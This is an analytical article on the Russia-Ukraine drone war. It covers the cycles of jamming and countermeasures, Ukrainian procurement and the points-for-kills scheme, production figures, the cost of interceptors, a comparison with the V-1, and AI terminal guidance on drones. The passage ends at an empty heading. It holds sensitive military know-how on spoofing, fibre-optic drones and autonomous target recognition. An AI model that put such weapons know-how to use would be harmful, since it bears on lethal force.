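Neither army has always adapted quickly. In 2023 a Russian developer, Aleksandr Barashkov, saw the need for an encrypted control link before Ukraine had introduced its own on a large scale. He and his colleagues built one called Kuznechik, or "Grasshopper", but the Russian military's purchasing officials derided it. Like the Luftwaffe with its flying bomb, the Russian army did not at first want a workable design that was available to it. It kept using mass-produced drones with poorly configured civilian radios, and Ukrainian units learned to spoof them. Kuznechik later did well in the fighting in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine invaded in August 2024.

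Russia may also have lost months to a badly designed antenna. By March 2024 some of its weapons carried an eight-element antenna, apparently made by putting two four-element units side by side. The share of Gerans that Ukraine brought down each month rose from 77 per cent in February to a peak of 97 per cent in May. What looks like a leaked Russian technical report blames the layout and recommends arranging the elements in a circle. Gerans had a circular antenna by January 2025. But it is not clear that they ever carried the faulty version, so the rise may have had other causes.

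Ukraine's worst delay was with fibre-optic drones. Its troops in Kursk depended on a single supply road, which Russian drones controlled by fibre-optic cable could attack despite Ukrainian jamming. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia there and withdrew in March 2025, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). That month Kyrylo Veres, a Ukrainian drone commander, estimated that only about one in ten of the country's drone units was using fibre-optic drones effectively.

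Ukrainians had copied the idea a year earlier, but they lacked a reliable supply of cable and trained pilots. One team commander told The Kyiv Independent that his pilots were still testing drones from several manufacturers and had no simple routine for using them. By mid-2025 Ukraine was catching up, and within months it had approved more than 80 designs of its own. But supply roads were still in danger that summer. In late July a soldier near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, said that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway, according to ISW, an American institute that follows the war.

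Soldiers who fought in Kursk said fibre-optic drones did much to make Ukraine's position there untenable, and Ukraine had no good defence against them at the time. The drones were probably not the only reason for the retreat, since an army with a single supply road is vulnerable to almost any weapon that can reach the road.

### How long a cycle lasts

Bendett concluded in the summer of 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to an article by David Axe for CEPA, a Washington think tank. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put the cycle at a few months, or sometimes only a few weeks for a change of frequency. Schwennesen and his co-authors give an average of six months.

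They are experts' estimates rather than measurements. Analysts follow official statements and social media, talk to soldiers and manufacturers, and study wreckage. Bendett himself warned in May 2025 that much of what Russia publishes about its drones is part of an information contest and needs careful checking. Soldiers and manufacturers know more, but each sees only part of the front, and manufacturers have products to sell.

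Changes to the Geran's antennas are better dated because Ukrainian specialists examine downed drones. Russia was fitting its own four-element antenna by mid-2023. A circular eight-element version appeared by January 2025, a 16-element version by March, a different 16-element layout by June, and a Russian-made 16-element antenna by the end of the year. The gaps are roughly 18, two, three and six months. CSIS describes the Geran as developing at a pace of weeks, but these dates suggest a pace of months, at least for antennas.

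This record dates the Russian antennas but not the improvements in Ukrainian jamming that are supposed to have prompted them. It therefore measures the time between versions of one side's device, not the time the other side takes to respond. Each version was also in use for some time before anyone found one in the wreckage.

The fighting in fog in late 2025 is a rare case in which both sides' moves can be roughly dated. In October Russian vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which hid them from ordinary drone cameras. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to four by the end of the month. If the cameras caused the decline, the cycle took about two months. Axe thinks they did, though changes in the weather or heavy Russian losses could explain part of it.

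Much of the disagreement over the length of a cycle comes from counting different kinds of change together.

| Kind of change | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Settings or software | New radio frequencies | A few weeks |
| New device | Geran antennas during 2025 | Two to six months between versions |
| General issue | Ukrainian fibre-optic drones after the first copy | 12 months to effective use by one drone unit in ten |

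An analyst could honestly report that Ukraine took one week, one year or two and a half years to respond to the fibre-optic drone, depending on what counts as a response. Ukrainians copied the drone in a week, but they needed a year to get it into effective use in a tenth of their drone units. In September 2026, 30 months after they copied it, it made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The longer figures matter more to the soldiers on the supply roads.

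Estimates of the average cycle also tend to leave out moves that nobody has answered. The electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary", but by December 2026, 33 months after Beskrestnov's report, there was still no way to jam a fibre-optic drone, and nets and shotguns stopped only some of them. Including such cases would make the average longer.

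The pace in Ukraine also has a precedent. In 1944 Britain needed nine or ten weeks to start bringing down three in four V-1s, which is within Bendett's range. But Germany hardly responded, while Russia and Ukraine have repeated the process for more than four years.

### Old ideas in large numbers

Most of the ideas in this contest are older than the war. American TOW missiles received their commands through a wire during the Cold War. For decades, military radios had used frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver keep changing channel together. The Shaheds that Russia bought from Iran in 2022 came with four-element anti-jamming antennas. Even the V-1's designers had allowed for the risk of jamming.

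The war did produce new combinations of existing technology. Nobody had previously put kilometres of optical fibre on cheap quadcopters and used them by the thousand. MILELRS combined military encryption with software that hobbyists had written for flying model aircraft. The trench jammer may be the closest thing to a new kind of device, but it is largely a smaller version of equipment that armies already carried on trucks.

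The war's clearest effect was on how widely armies used fibre-optic drones. Ukraine's first one worked in 2022 but was far too expensive. Molloy's manufacturer says production of suitable fibre grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025, once both armies wanted it. It is hard to think of a peacetime customer who would have bought millions of single-use cables. Without the war, a few laboratories or police forces might have flown such drones by now, but an army would very probably not have adopted them as its standard attack drone.

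Civilian demand has since made cable expensive for Ukraine again, as it was in 2022, when the cost held back the Ukrainian prototype. Construction of AI data centres, which need enormous amounts of optical fibre, has caused a shortage, and one Ukrainian defence company reports a tenfold price rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*. Russia has secured 37 million miles of fibre.

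## How battlefield experience reaches the factory in Ukraine and Russia

When an enemy's countermeasure works, someone has to turn soldiers' complaints into a new product. German engineers knew little about how the V-1 performed over England, and the weapon hardly changed. Ukrainian soldiers can contact a drone's manufacturer directly, and many units can buy the next version with their own money.

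### From a complaint to a delivery

If a Ukrainian unit's interceptor drones are too slow to catch Russia's new jet-powered drones, the unit can first try to modify them. Ukrainian units build and alter drones close to the front, according to CEPA, so soldiers with a problem have people nearby who can fix it. One soldier told Molloy that an ordinary camera drone flies only 3 kilometres, but with different antennas and signal boosters his team could send one 15 kilometres out and back if nobody jammed it.

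A unit that wants a drone twice as fast needs a manufacturer, because new antennas will not provide that speed. Brave1, the government programme that gives grants for new military technology, runs an online store, Brave1 Market, where units have been able to order custom drones since August 2026 (InternetUA, *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"*, 2026). The unit states the performance, quantity and delivery date it wants, and can specify more than 17 features, such as the radio link and the cameras. The system sends the request to possible suppliers, and the unit compares their bids without seeing who made them. If several bids offer identical performance, an automatic auction picks the cheapest. The unit then signs a contract directly with the manufacturer.

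New models normally need codification, the state's formal approval for military supply. Custom orders can include uncodified models, which saves time but removes a check. For now, units can place these orders only with their own funds.

Manufacturers often test new weapons at the front. The Ukrainian company Wild Hornets was hitting Russian jet drones with its new Sting S interceptor while still planning mass production, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026).

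Delivery has also become faster. DOT-Chain Defence, the state's online system for ordering and delivering weapons, began in the summer of 2025. *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the system was delivering one in five of the drones that Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency bought, and that more than 500 combat units were ordering from it. A month later, *What do front-line units pick most* (Mukhina, 2026) put the delivery time for items in stock at about eight days.

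The eight-day figure applies only to equipment that a factory has already made. Major changes to a long-range drone take four to six weeks, according to Molloy, and a new system takes seven months to reach combat, according to Kovaliov, the pilot instructor.

### Delta and the points scheme

Delta is software that gives Ukrainian forces a shared map of the battlefield. It combines drone video, data from other sensors and reports from observers in close to real time. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka created it. Soldiers at the front value its ability to work offline. There is too much video for people to watch, so AI tools search it for targets. Late in 2024, one such platform was spotting as many as 12,000 items of Russian equipment each week, according to CEPA.

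Ukraine also uses Delta to collect evidence for a scheme that rewards units for confirmed hits. It began testing the scheme, Army of Drones Bonus, usually known as ePoints, in August 2024. Units upload video of their hits to Delta, officials check it, and the units exchange their points for equipment on Brave1 Market. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NV reports that more than 420 drone units had joined by mid-2025.

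The government changes the point values as its priorities change. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The government raised the reward for killing a soldier from 2 points to 6 when Russia began sending more small groups forward on foot or on motorbikes. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as much as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* gives later values of 12 points for a soldier killed and 8 for one wounded.

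Drone units now get much of their equipment through the scheme. Delo.ua's *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн* reports that more than 400 units used points to order equipment worth 33 billion hryvnias, roughly $750 million, in under a year. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told RBC-Ukraine in *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* that the market had sold over 35 billion hryvnias' worth of drones in a year. If the two periods roughly match, units used points for nearly everything they bought there. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) that the scheme had delivered over 181,000 items since the start of the year. These come on top of normal supplies, and about 95 per cent of drone units use the scheme, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills"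 procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*.

The data may be as useful to the ministry as the motivation, because officials can see which drones produce results and buy more of them. Molloy reports that the scheme's data ranked the Vampire, a heavy bomber drone that flies mostly at night, as the most effective strike system of 2025. That ranking presumably depends on the point values, which officials set.

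The scheme also sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spend too long claiming each other's hits, and that some attack already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Hrytseniuk describes the principle as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The approach gives drones to crews who use them well, but it also favours units with many visible targets over those holding a difficult position in fog. A unit that has run out of drones cannot earn the points to replace them, which is one reason the normal supply system still matters.

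At first the scheme covered only drone strikes, but the ministry later added reconnaissance, ground robots, sniper fire and short-range air defence. Soldiers disagree about the scheme's effect on morale. One told the BBC that little else motivated his exhausted comrades, while another said that points would not stop people from deserting.

### Russia's bigger factories

Russia's army has often been slow to adopt what its developers offer, as with the Kuznechik control link. It has done better at getting a few designs produced in very large factories.

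The Shahed is the main example. Iran began supplying Russia with drones and drone technology in 2022, and later that year the two countries agreed to set up a plant in Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's drone pipeline* (2026). The plant, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, makes the Iranian Shahed-136 under the name Geran-2. The Kyiv Independent reports that there is a second production line in Izhevsk, and that Alabuga has used teenagers as young as 14 on its assembly lines and recruited over a thousand women from Africa.

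Russia has also built up specialised drone units. The best known is Rubicon, which the defence ministry set up in 2024. Its crews test new equipment in combat and hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles, so the unit does some of the work that Ukraine spreads over hundreds of units. In September 2026 the state defence corporation Rostec was promoting a supply platform somewhat like Brave1. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 9, 2026* notes that 60 per cent of applications came from corporations and large businesses, and that it is unclear whether soldiers will be able to use the platform.

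Russia has developed its Geran drones quickly. It first used the jet-powered Geran-3 in quantity on 30 July 2025, and within about a year it had stopped making it in favour of two better models. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) dates series production of the Geran-4 to January 2026. Some Gerans also carry cameras and modems that let an operator in Russia watch the flight and change course. Russian engineers can therefore see what happens over enemy territory, which the V-1's designers could not. These drones need trained operators and special equipment, which may have limited how many Russia could launch, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026).

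### How many drones each side makes

Most production figures come from governments or armies that are at war, and they count different things.

| What | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones, 2025 | 4.5 million made | Molloy |
| Russian drones of all kinds, 2025 | About 2 million made | Estimate in the business press |
| Russian Shahed-type drones and decoys, 2025 | 54,538 launched | Ukrainian official reports |
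| Russian Shahed-type drones and decoys, 2026 | Over 100,000 ordered | Ukrainian intelligence claim |
| Ukrainian long-range drones, 2025 | About 30,000 sorties | Molloy |

*Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month* (Aris, 2026) gives the Russian total, and *Russia increases its defense procurement for various types of Shahed drones* (Ukrinform, 2026) gives the order for 2026. Ukraine seems to make more than twice as many small drones as Russia makes drones of all kinds. But Molloy also says that Ukraine's forces used a little over 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million in the year. Some of the remaining two million or so may have been in storage, in use for training or on their way to the front, or the production figure may be too high.

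Estimates of Geran output in January 2026 differ by a factor of almost three. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day, according to DroneXL (2026). UNITED24 Media reports that Defense Express, a Ukrainian publication, used data from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, to estimate 142 a day, rising to 455 by December.

The lower figure looks more plausible. At 404 a day, Russia would have made about 12,500 drones that month, but it had launched only 5,131 in December. It would have had to store the rest, and Welsch cites an analysis of serial numbers that found no sign of large stockpiles before mid-2026. If output rose steadily from 142 to 455 a day, the total for 2026 would be about 109,000, which fits the order for more than 100,000. But both figures are based on HUR's information, so they do not confirm each other.

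### Chinese parts on both sides

Ukrainian companies make more than 90 per cent of the drones Ukraine uses on the battlefield, according to CEPA, but they often assemble them from foreign parts. A manufacturer told Molloy that his company buys fibre-optic cable from China, "same as Russia", and winds it onto its own spools. Ukraine is trying to reduce this dependence, for example by replacing the Chinese Mavic camera drone with a local version called the Shmavik.

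Russia's newest weapons depend on China more heavily. HUR's deputy head says that every turbojet engine in the Geran-4 and Geran-5 is Chinese and costs $35,000 to $40,000, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* reports. HUR also found 45 foreign parts in a Geran-3, from countries including the United States, Germany and Japan as well as China. It puts output at about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, so the engines alone cost:

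3,000 × $35,000-40,000 = $105-120 million a month

Chinese parts let both armies build drones quickly because civilian factories already mass-produce many of these parts cheaply. Relying on them also exposes drone production to decisions made in China. Welsch reports that Russia's own engine production has bottlenecks, and that having to import costly engines slows the switch to jets.

### The price of bringing one down

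The contest between the Shahed and the interceptor drone shows how this system works. Around 2023 a Ukrainian instructor suggested flying small drones into other drones in mid-air, but soldiers thought it was impossible. A Ukrainian unit first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024. Two years later, interceptors accounted for about a third of the long-range drones Ukraine brought down, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

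Interceptors need to know where to look. More than 10,000 microphones and phones on poles listen for Shaheds flying too low for radar, and software works out their path. A crew then launches an interceptor and steers it into the target. CEPA gives the price of one model, the P1-Sun, as about $1,000 and of another, the Octopus, as about $3,000. In one month crews flew about 6,300 sorties and brought down more than 1,500 drones:

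6,300 ÷ 1,500 = 4.2 sorties for each drone brought down

4.2 × $1,000-3,000 = $4,200-12,600

This figure is the maximum cost of the interceptors per kill at those prices, because it assumes that crews never reused one that missed. It excludes the crews' training and pay, the sensors and the launch equipment.

Molloy puts the price of the attacking drone at $35,000, roughly three to eight times what the interceptors cost per kill. An air-defence missile costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Even if it hit every time, a $1 million missile would cost 80 to 240 times as much per kill as the interceptors.

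Decoys reduce the interceptors' cost advantage over the attacking drones. About 40 per cent of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in late 2025 were decoys, meant to waste the defenders' time and ammunition. If interceptors hit decoys in the same proportion, Ukraine needed about seven sorties to hit each armed drone, at a cost of $7,000 to $21,000. That is still cheaper than the $35,000 attacking drone, and the building it was aimed at may be worth far more.

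As interceptors spread, the share of drones Ukraine brought down rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). The ministry also credited other new air defences, so interceptors were probably only part of the reason.

### When the drones got faster

Russia responded by making its drones faster. The first Shaheds flew at about 185 kilometres an hour, while the Geran-4 can reach 500. A crew defending 20 kilometres of sky has about six and a half minutes to stop the slower drone and less than two and a half to stop the faster one. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour would gain almost 2 kilometres a minute on the slower Geran-2, but it could not catch a Geran-4 at full speed. Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last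 year* (2026) explains that some Ukrainian interceptors could no longer do the job they were built for.

Ukraine brought down 90.1 per cent of all long-range drones in June 2026 and 86.8 per cent in July, a drop that Welsch estimates meant 160 more hits on infrastructure. It did much worse against jet-powered drones, nearly half of which got through at the start of the summer. Its interception rate against them then improved unevenly.

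| Reported in 2026 | Share of jets stopped | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September | 55% | Jet drones generally |
| 30 September | 84% | Includes jammed drones; 146 stopped in one daytime raid |
| 9 October | 83% | 38 of 46 in one night's attack |
| 27 October | Nearly 60% | Geran-4s; up to 80% in some attacks |
| 30 November | 77% | One week; 255 not shot down |

These figures come, in order, from Zoria (2026), *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*; NV (2026), *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*; NV's report on the October attack; Murdoch (2026), *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*; and Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The two highest rates cover single attacks, so they are weak evidence of the trend, much like the figure for 28 August 1944 in the V-1 campaign. The others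 suggest a steady rise from 55 to 77 per cent in about two months.

New interceptors helped Ukraine stop Russian drones. By October it had one that flew at 600 kilometres an hour and another that reached 700. It also used F-16 and Mirage fighters, which cost far more to fly than any interceptor drone, so the average cost of stopping a Russian drone has almost certainly risen.

Vivdych's figures for the last week of November show how much the attacks had changed. Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the other drones, and about 70 of those others got through. So Russia launched roughly:

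jets: 255 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 1,100

others: 70 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 780

Jets made up nearly 60 per cent of the drones launched and almost 80 per cent of those that got through. Although Ukraine had become much better at stopping jets since the summer, about 46 drones a day were getting past its defences, compared with 20 a day in 2025.

The extra speed is expensive for Russia too. The engine of a Geran-4 costs about as much as an entire Geran-2, so the jet is the better buy only if enough of them arrive. With 9 per cent of slower drones and 23 per cent of jets getting through, the two cost the same per arrival when:

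price of a jet = $35,000 × 23 ÷ 9 ≈ $89,000

In September, 45 per cent of jets got through. At that rate, Russia could have paid up to $175,000 per jet. Better interception therefore halved what a jet was worth to Russia, but didn't make it a clearly bad purchase. These figures are rough because the slower group includes cheap decoys and warheads differ in size. Russia seems to think the jets are worth buying. President Zelenskyy, citing Russian internal documents, said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

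According to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, the newest Shaheds may reach 1,000 kilometres an hour, and one Ukrainian lawmaker argues that stopping them will take missiles as well as interceptor drones.

### A V-1 with better aim

Like the V-1, the Geran is cheap enough to launch at cities in large numbers, and both weapons forced defenders to find something fast and affordable to stop them.

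| | V-1, June 1944-March 1945 | Shahed and Geran |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7,488 observed by British defences | 54,538 launched in 2025, about 32,200 of them armed |
| Brought down | 53% of those observed | 87% of those launched in 2025 |
| Price | About a third of a fighter | $35,000 for a Geran-2 |
| Accuracy | 31% within 15 or 30 km in tests | Can aim at a single building |
| Speed | About 550 km/h at the English coast | 185 km/h; up to 500 for a Geran-4 |
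| Warhead | About 850 kg | 50-90 kg on the jet models |

Hill estimated that a V-2 took as much effort as 20 V-1s or six or seven fighters, so a V-1 took about a third as much effort as a fighter. A modern fighter costs tens of millions of dollars, and a Geran-2 costs about a thousandth of that or less. This makes the defender's problem harder than it was in 1944. Hill could send fighters after V-1s without spending much more than the Germans had, whereas a single modern missile can cost more than a dozen Gerans.

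In 2025 Russia launched an average of 88 armed drones a day against the whole of Ukraine, slightly fewer than the 100 or so V-1s a day that Germany was sending towards London in June 1944. Each V-1 also carried much more explosive. Even if all 7,263 drones that got through in 2025 had each carried 90 kilograms of explosive, their combined charge would have been about a third of that carried by the 2,419 V-1s that reached London.

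Satellite navigation lets Russia aim Geran drones at a particular substation or port, so it can wear down a power grid with small warheads. Because the V-1 could hardly be aimed at anything smaller than London, it mostly killed people and caused damage at random.

The interception rates are not directly comparable, since Ukraine's is a share of drones launched and Britain's is a share of V-1s observed. If we count only armed drones and assume that everything that got through was armed, Ukraine's rate for 2025 falls to 77 per cent. The trends differ more than the rates themselves. Britain's rate rose until the attack ended, because the V-1 stayed the same and Allied troops eventually captured its launch sites. Ukraine's has gone up and down as Russia changed its drones, and the Ukrainian army has no prospect of capturing Alabuga.

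The jet-powered Geran gives Ukraine the same problem that the V-1 gave Hill, whose pursuers were only slightly faster than their targets. After four years of development, the Geran-4 is still a little slower than the V-1 was.

### What the speed costs

Ukraine's method produces many incompatible models. Molloy's study warns of a "zoo of drones", and CEPA observes that drones from so many workshops lack the standardisation an alliance like NATO needs. Pilots have to learn several control systems, and a spare part for one drone may not fit the next. Incompatibility was part of Ukraine's trouble with fibre-optic drones. Ukrainian manufacturers have begun to settle on common, interchangeable parts, though this makes it harder for small workshops to try something new.

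Quality is uneven because a unit that orders an uncodified drone may be its first serious tester. Brave1 Market lets soldiers leave reviews, which should help good products spread, but the first buyers of a bad drone have already paid for it and may have relied on it in combat.

Drones can also be out of date when they arrive. If Russian jammers change frequency every few weeks, a large order that takes three months to fill may reach the front with the wrong radios. Small orders reduce this risk but cost more per drone. Interceptors are the clearest recent example. Ukraine had expanded production of models for chasing slow Shaheds just as Russia turned to jet-powered drones. Russia has the same problem on a larger scale. It had about 6,200 Gerans of all versions in storage in August 2026, by HUR's estimate, and has been using more of its older Geran-2s near the front.

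Corruption is a risk wherever officers can choose a supplier and sign a contract quickly. A commander could write a specification that only a friend's company can meet, or reject the best bid without a good reason. Brave1's custom orders have some safeguards. Bidders stay anonymous, the system records every step, a unit that refuses to buy has to give its reasons, and either side can file a complaint. Anonymity is less useful if a company has already told the unit what it intends to offer, and companies can easily do this through the direct contact that makes Ukrainian drones improve so quickly.

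## Whether jamming has pushed drones toward autonomy

A fibre-optic cable keeps a drone connected to its pilot when jamming blocks the radio signal. Another way around jamming is to give the drone enough autonomy to finish its attack alone. Autonomy is the extent to which a machine finds, selects and attacks a target without a person deciding at each step.

The argument that jamming caused the move to autonomy is that jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, which makes drones that can do without the link more valuable, so both armies pay for autonomy software. Valle (2026) takes this view in the Norwegian headline *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (roughly, "Jamming is forcing AI drones into existence in Ukraine"). There is good evidence that jamming cuts the link, but it is less clear how much the software helps, and armies might want it for other reasons.

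### The last 500 metres

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law of its terminal guidance. A pilot flew a drone by hand outside Kyiv and selected an old car that an employee was driving. When the software locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The drone's onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres of a flight.

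Jamming is usually strongest during a drone's final approach, because the drone is then closest to whatever the jammer is protecting. A pilot with a good radio link may therefore keep control long enough to choose a target, then lose control before reaching it. Terminal guidance software that steers only the last 500 metres can't help if the link fails 2 kilometres out, so it works best with a jam-resistant link.

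The value of the software depends on how often the link fails. Suppose jamming cuts the link in half of all attacks. Pilots hit the target 40 per cent of the time when the link holds and never when it fails, while the software hits it 30 per cent of the time after the link has failed. Then:

hit rate without the software = 0.5 × 40 = 20 per cent

hit rate with the software = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 per cent

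The software produces 75 per cent more hits from the same number of drones, so it is worth buying if it raises the price of a drone by less than 75 per cent. If jamming cuts the link in 80 per cent of attacks, the software raises the hit rate from 8 to 32 per cent, and the army could pay up to four times as much per drone. If the link never fails, the software adds nothing. The example supports the idea that more jamming makes autonomy more attractive.

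The Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that investigators have found in Russian drones, costs several hundred dollars, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). A whole FPV drone costs about the same, so adding the computer could double the price. At the hit rates above, that would pay off only if jamming cut the link in more than four out of seven attacks. Holding a lock on a target takes less computing than searching for one, so drones that only hold a lock can probably use cheaper parts.

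### What "autonomous" covers

People use the word "autonomous" for several different abilities. NPR, for example, calls The Fourth Law's drone autonomous although a pilot flies it most of the way and picks the target.

| What the software does | What a person still does | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a lock on a chosen target | Flies the drone close and picks the target | Dozens of Ukrainian units use one maker's model; Russia has similar systems |
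| Recognises types of target | Picks or confirms a target | On sale to Ukrainian units; in some Russian drones |
| Navigates by camera | Sets the destination | Both armies; scale unclear |
| Coordinates several drones | Sets the group's task | Limited signs in Russian drones; larger swarms unconfirmed |
| Selects a target | Sets the area and the types of target before launch | Tests, some of them in combat |

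A drone can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a long-range drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures may fly accurately to fixed coordinates but be unable to recognise what is there.

Holding a lock is also much easier than selecting a target. The software only has to find the same patch of the picture a fraction of a second later and steer towards it. To select a target, it has to search an unfamiliar scene and decide what counts as a target.

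### How a small computer recognises a truck

A camera picture reaches the processor as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness or colour of one point. A neural network puts these numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its early stages respond to simple features such as edges, and later stages to combinations of them, such as wheels under a flat bed. The network outputs boxes around parts of the picture, each with a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". The software ignores any box that scores below a set threshold.

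Developers don't write rules for recognising a truck. They show the network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the multipliers to reduce the errors. Training takes a lot of computing power, but running the finished network takes far less, especially if developers use a smaller network and smaller pictures. This sacrifices some accuracy but lets them use a processor cheap enough to lose with the drone.

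Fog, rain, smoke and darkness hide the detail the network needs to recognise targets. Thermal cameras help in the dark, but their images look different, so the network needs training on those too. A distant vehicle may cover only a few pixels, and a good decoy can produce the same features as a real target. The network may also miss vehicles that weren't in its training images, or mislabel them with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms, but the network misses more real targets.

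A drone can also recognise a target but fail to reach it. A Russian drone that attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was trained to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a nearby building.

Because the battlefield keeps changing, armies have to keep retraining their networks. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes Mushtra-E, a Russian system for doing this. It collects pictures from a unit's own drones, checks them, retrains the network and sends the new version back to the drones.

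### How much of this armies use

More than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on drones with AI in August 2026, and Brave1 Market offered 46 such products, according to defence ministry figures in ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). The ministry still wanted machine vision on every drone at the front, a goal that Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation and later the defence minister, had described to Resilience Media in October 2025.

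These figures are counts of companies and products, and NPR's "dozens" refers to units. None of them gives the number of drones delivered, or their share of the millions that Ukraine makes. For interceptors, *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) reports that AI-driven systems had brought down dozens of Russian drones by June 2026. CEPA's figures show that interceptors as a whole brought down more than 1,500 in a single month, which suggests that AI was still responsible for very few.

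The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said in July that AI was appearing along the whole front on ordinary Russian Molniyas, cheap drones that look like model aeroplanes. He told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month (*Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026), but that figure covers every kind of Molniya and doesn't show how many carried AI.

The few accounts from soldiers are favourable. Members of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to their account in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), it can pick out a target, lock on and hit it, with or without a pilot, even under jamming. A front-line user quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* said AI can spot a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. Both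 accounts suggest the software is useful in combat, but neither gives a success rate.

Independent checks have cast doubt on some makers' claims. The Russian company ZALA Aero says its Lancet attack drone has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering. But a Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over the final approach. So the Lancet very probably has terminal guidance, even if a person steered it in that particular strike.

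Claims about drone swarms have the least support. A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide up a task without a separate pilot for each. The Russian company Kronshtadt had been promoting swarms since 2021, with plans for one large drone to direct up to ten small ones, but by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen one. Because Russia readily sends half-finished weapons to the front, CSIS takes the absence of swarms as a sign that they do not work yet.

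CSIS reports that a Russian drone, the V2U, appears to follow others of its type by recognising markings painted on them. This simpler kind of coordination would fit well with the argument that jamming has pushed drones toward autonomy, because drones that coordinate by sight have no radio link to jam.

### The missing hit rates

Comparing the same drone with and without terminal guidance, against similar targets and under the same jamming, would show how much the software helps. Figures from such comparisons are hard to find. The closest is a photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, which gives AI-assisted interceptor drones a success rate "as high as 95%".

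For interceptors in general, CEPA's figures work out at only about 24 per cent of sorties. The comparison does not show that AI makes interceptors four times as effective, because "as high as" describes the best result, probably from one model or unit, while the 24 per cent covers a whole month of flights. The higher figure may also leave out sorties in which the crew never found a target. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, so it has a reason to present the technology favourably.

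The demonstration for NPR doesn't settle the matter either, because it showed one drone reaching one car in a field with nobody trying to stop it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective". A better hit rate couldn't produce that gain, since even if ordinary drones hit only one time in a hundred, a perfect drone would be 100 times as effective.

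Armies keep buying these drones, which suggests that units find them useful. But the purchases are weak evidence of how useful the drones are, since a unit under heavy jamming may reasonably buy one that only might work.

### Attacks without an operator

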